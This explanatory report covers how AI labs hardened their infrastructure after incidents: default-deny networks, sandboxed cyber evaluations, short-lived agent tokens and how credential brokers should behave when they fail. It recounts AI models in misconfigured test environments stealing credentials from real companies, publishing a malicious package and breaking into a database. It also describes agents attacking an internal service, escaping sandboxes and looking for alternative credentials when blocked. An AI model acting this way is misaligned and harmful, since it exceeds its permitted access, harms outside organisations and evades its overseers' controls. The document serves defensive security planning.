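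Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so a job fails if someone forgets to add a rule allowing the traffic it needs. This causes more interruptions than allowing traffic by default, but it gives the company a better chance of finding its mistakes, because the job's owner complains. On a network that allows traffic by default, forgetting to add a blocking rule leaves a path open, and probably nobody notices.

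Internal services must also verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder with a network path to a service still needs a credential. As at Hugging Face, this does not stop an intruder who has taken over a service and can use its identity.

For cyber evaluations, Anthropic now asks its outside testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the API of the model being tested, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic says it follows the same practice internally. This setup resembles the proxies in Anthropic's products, but an evaluation is easier to restrict because it connects to far fewer destinations than a coding session.

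### Four incidents at an evaluation partner

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and it later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model on a hacking exercise attacked real organisations from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Nolan (2026) identifies the company that ran the environments as Irregular, which had left internet access on by mistake (*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). In one exercise Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and read several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One was a security company's malware scanner. Claude obtained credentials from it and used them to get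 into the company's database (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

The scanner had the same weakness as a poorly designed agent runtime. A malware scanner examines untrusted code, so its owner should assume that such code may sometimes read whatever the scanner can read. If the scanner had held no database credential, or one that worked only from the company's own addresses, Claude would have gained much less from the package.

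Blocking network access would have prevented these incidents, but keeping API keys outside the sandbox would not have, because the models used credentials and weak points they found on the internet. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also says its own internal security played no part. That is plausible because another company ran the systems, but Anthropic chose to rely on that company's setup as almost its only defence. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI disclosed a similar case involving Irregular, which traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault in one evaluation scenario.

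### What the companies say they paid

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amounts. Right after the July incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Fairly quickly, it restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, but others needed changes first.

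The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environment first. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold and many other workloads were waiting to move.

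Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers and some researchers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers had worked on this from the beginning of April to the end of June, that would be about 37 engineer-years. The true figure could be higher or lower, because Anthropic does not say when each person started or finished.

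| Stated cost | What else the same effort covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks without reinforcement learning on models intended for release | More monitoring, attacks on its own defences |
| OpenAI, workloads held until they moved to the new environment | Stricter rules for Astra and all cyber-related work |
| OpenAI, 11 days without frontier training in September and October | Repairs to monitoring and shutdown systems |
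| Anthropic, about 150 engineers reassigned and most new features paused | Reliability, privacy, protection of model weights |
| Anthropic, several weeks without its higher-risk training environments | A classifier that detects attempts to escape |

Access controls account for only part of OpenAI's two-week training pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also concluded that Astra might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI might therefore have paused even if its agents had never left the sandbox. It was also demanding stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended, and gathering that evidence takes time however good the network rules are.

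OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists delayed training runs together with quarantining a model, improving security and speeding up alignment training, without attributing a number of days to each. Anthropic's costs are similarly mixed. In April it also froze changes to its training environments for about a month, mainly to fix tasks that rewarded cheating. The freeze was expensive too, but had little to do with credentials or networks.

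Much of the expense probably came from changing systems already in use. OpenAI had to stop jobs, work out what each one needed and move it. A company starting from scratch could give each job its own identity and a short list of destinations before anybody depended on broader access. It would still have to design and run the controls, but it would avoid the migration and the resulting research delays.

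The only percentage OpenAI gives is for monitoring a model's reasoning and actions, which adds 20% to the computing the model uses. The extra computing varies considerably between kinds of work, and OpenAI applies this monitoring only to part of what it runs, so the figure does not mean that security takes up 20% of its computing. It also excludes virtual machines, network rules and issuing credentials.

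Monitoring makes revocation faster. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they follow this rule, W, the time between noticing and acting, cannot again reach the forty days it lasted in May and June. OpenAI estimates that this system would have caught the July activity more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

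### Renewing tokens for 30,000 agents

Short-lived credentials have a running cost even when nothing goes wrong, because agents need replacements. Take 30,000 agents running at once, a figure that Anthropic gave in September 2026, and give each of them a 15-minute token for one service. An agent that waits until its token expires may lose access in the middle of a task, so suppose it renews the token halfway through. For $N$ agents with a token lifetime $L$, renewing after a fraction $f$ of that lifetime, the load is

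$$\frac{N}{fL} = \frac{30{,}000}{0.5 \times 900 \text{ seconds}} \approx 67 \text{ requests per second}$$

If each agent needs separate tokens for four services, the total is about 267 requests per second.

This is a modest load for a well-built service. He and Yu's broker added about 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS. If a renewal took that long, only about nine would be in progress for each service at any moment. However, the load depends heavily on the credential lifetime.

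| Token lifetime | Each agent renews every | Requests per second, one service | Longest outage before agents start losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1,000 | 30 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67 | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 17 | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.7 | 12 hours |

The outage column may matter more to an operator than the load, because with one-minute tokens, restarting the broker could interrupt work across the whole company. Agents could reduce the load by renewing later. If they waited until 80% of a 15-minute token's lifetime had passed, the load would fall from 67 to 42 requests per second, but each agent would have three minutes to recover from a failed renewal instead of seven and a half.

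Long tasks multiply the chances of failure. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. An agent working for that long on 15-minute tokens would renew between 80 and 272 times for every service it used. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails even after several attempts. The chance of at least one interruption in a 34-hour run is then

$$1 - 0.9999^{272} \approx 2.7\%$$

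With one-hour tokens, the same run needs 68 renewals and the chance falls to about 0.7%. Either figure is tolerable if the agent can resume from saved progress, but much less so if it has to start again.

Software that reads a token once at startup and keeps using it is harder to accommodate. A company that shortens token lifetimes without checking for such software will have to either let jobs fail or allow a long exception, like the year-long one in Kubernetes.

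These figures also assume that no person has to approve a renewal. At 67 requests per second, sending one in 1,000 to a person would produce 240 reviews an hour. If each took a minute, four people would have to be reviewing at all times. A broker for this many agents therefore has to decide almost everything automatically, and its protection depends on how well its rules describe each task.

### When the broker is slow or unavailable

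An agent can renew a token in the background, so the delay need not slow its work. But a broker that handles every action delays each one. At 137 milliseconds per change, 1,000 firewall changes would take an extra two and a quarter minutes. This hardly matters if the agent works for hours between changes, but it may matter to a program that makes thousands of small calls in a row.

An outage that stops token renewal does more harm. Suppose 30,000 agents use 15-minute tokens and renew them halfway through, with renewals spread evenly over time. No agent loses access in the first seven and a half minutes of the outage, but about 10,000 have lost it after ten minutes, and all of them have after fifteen.

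A shorter outage can still overload the broker when it ends. After five minutes, 20,000 agents are overdue for renewal. If they all request it in the same second, the broker receives 300 times its usual load and may fail again. Agents can avoid this by waiting a random time before each retry. The operator also needs enough spare capacity to clear the backlog before more tokens expire.

The company has to decide in advance what happens when the broker cannot answer. If the system refuses access (fails closed), work stops, so a company whose business depends on its agents may find it tempting to allow access without a decision (fail open). But failing open gives an intruder a reason to take the broker offline. In early July, OpenAI's agents made Artifactory unavailable by sending it too much traffic. If a broker failed open, agents could remove its restrictions in the same way, even by accident.

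For most work, it is better to refuse new access during an outage and let existing tokens run until they expire. A longer token lifetime lets agents keep working further into the outage, but it also gives a thief more time to use a stolen token. The company could choose one hour for reading internal documentation and a few minutes for changing a production database, where an interruption is usually better than an unauthorised change.

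Failing closed creates a further problem with very persistent agents. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings during training when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Anthropic warns its testing partners that an agent with an impossible task will often look for another way to complete it. An agent that loses its token halfway through a task is in a similar position, and may start searching for another credential. Neither company reports testing this case. A sensible precaution is to pause an agent when it can't renew its access, instead of letting it keep trying.

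Stricter network rules can also make tasks impossible. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files linked from the internet. It could not reach them and ended up attacking Artifactory. Whenever a company removes a destination, someone should therefore check which tasks still need it. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable before they run it.

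### Keeping the rules correct

Someone has to write a rule for each kind of access and revise it when the work changes. Suppose a company has 40 kinds of agent and each uses ten services, so it needs 400 rules. If each rule changes twice a year, staff will make 800 changes, or about three every working day. If 1% of those changes accidentally grant too much access, the company adds eight security gaps a year.

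Narrow access rules take more work to maintain than broad ones because they have to change whenever a task changes, but they limit what an intruder can do. A company under pressure will probably widen a rule that keeps breaking a job, and may never narrow it again. An expiry date on each exception would help, since somebody would have to justify keeping it.

OpenAI warns in its technical report that several changes that each look harmless can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. Its September breakout began with one configuration error, and the incidents at Irregular began with another. Careful design in August or April therefore can't replace regular testing. OpenAI now attacks its own boundaries continuously with its strongest models, which uses a lot of computing, though it doesn't say how much.

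Under Anthropic's requirements, a partner should verify that the sandbox has no internet access before running an evaluation. It should then have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox this way at length because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs. This much work is easier to justify for an evaluation of hacking ability than for an agent that files expense reports. Such an agent could use a standard sandbox that a specialist team tests for everyone.

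### Tracing one agent through many credentials

Short-lived credentials also make investigations harder if nothing links them. An agent that works for 34 hours with 15-minute tokens for four services uses more than 500 tokens. A service may record only the token it received, so an investigator has to match each one to the agent, the task and the person who started it. When the broker makes the calls itself, the service's logs may attribute every request to the broker, and the investigator has to compare them with the broker's own logs.

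The records take little storage. At 67 renewals a second, a broker issues about 5.8 million tokens a day for one service, which comes to less than six gigabytes a day if each record takes a kilobyte. It is harder to get every system to keep the same task label, including systems that belong to other companies. AWS's source identity keeps a label across AWS sessions, but does not carry it into a customer database or an outside queue.

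Anthropic's search for incidents suggests how much work missing records can create. It first examined about 141,000 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed other runs that had internet access, including the one in which the fourth incident occurred. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. It found no further incidents of similar severity. With a reliable record of each run's network settings, Anthropic might have identified the affected runs directly. SC Media's commentary recommends that buyers ask their evaluators for such a record, including the configuration that applied and who approved it.
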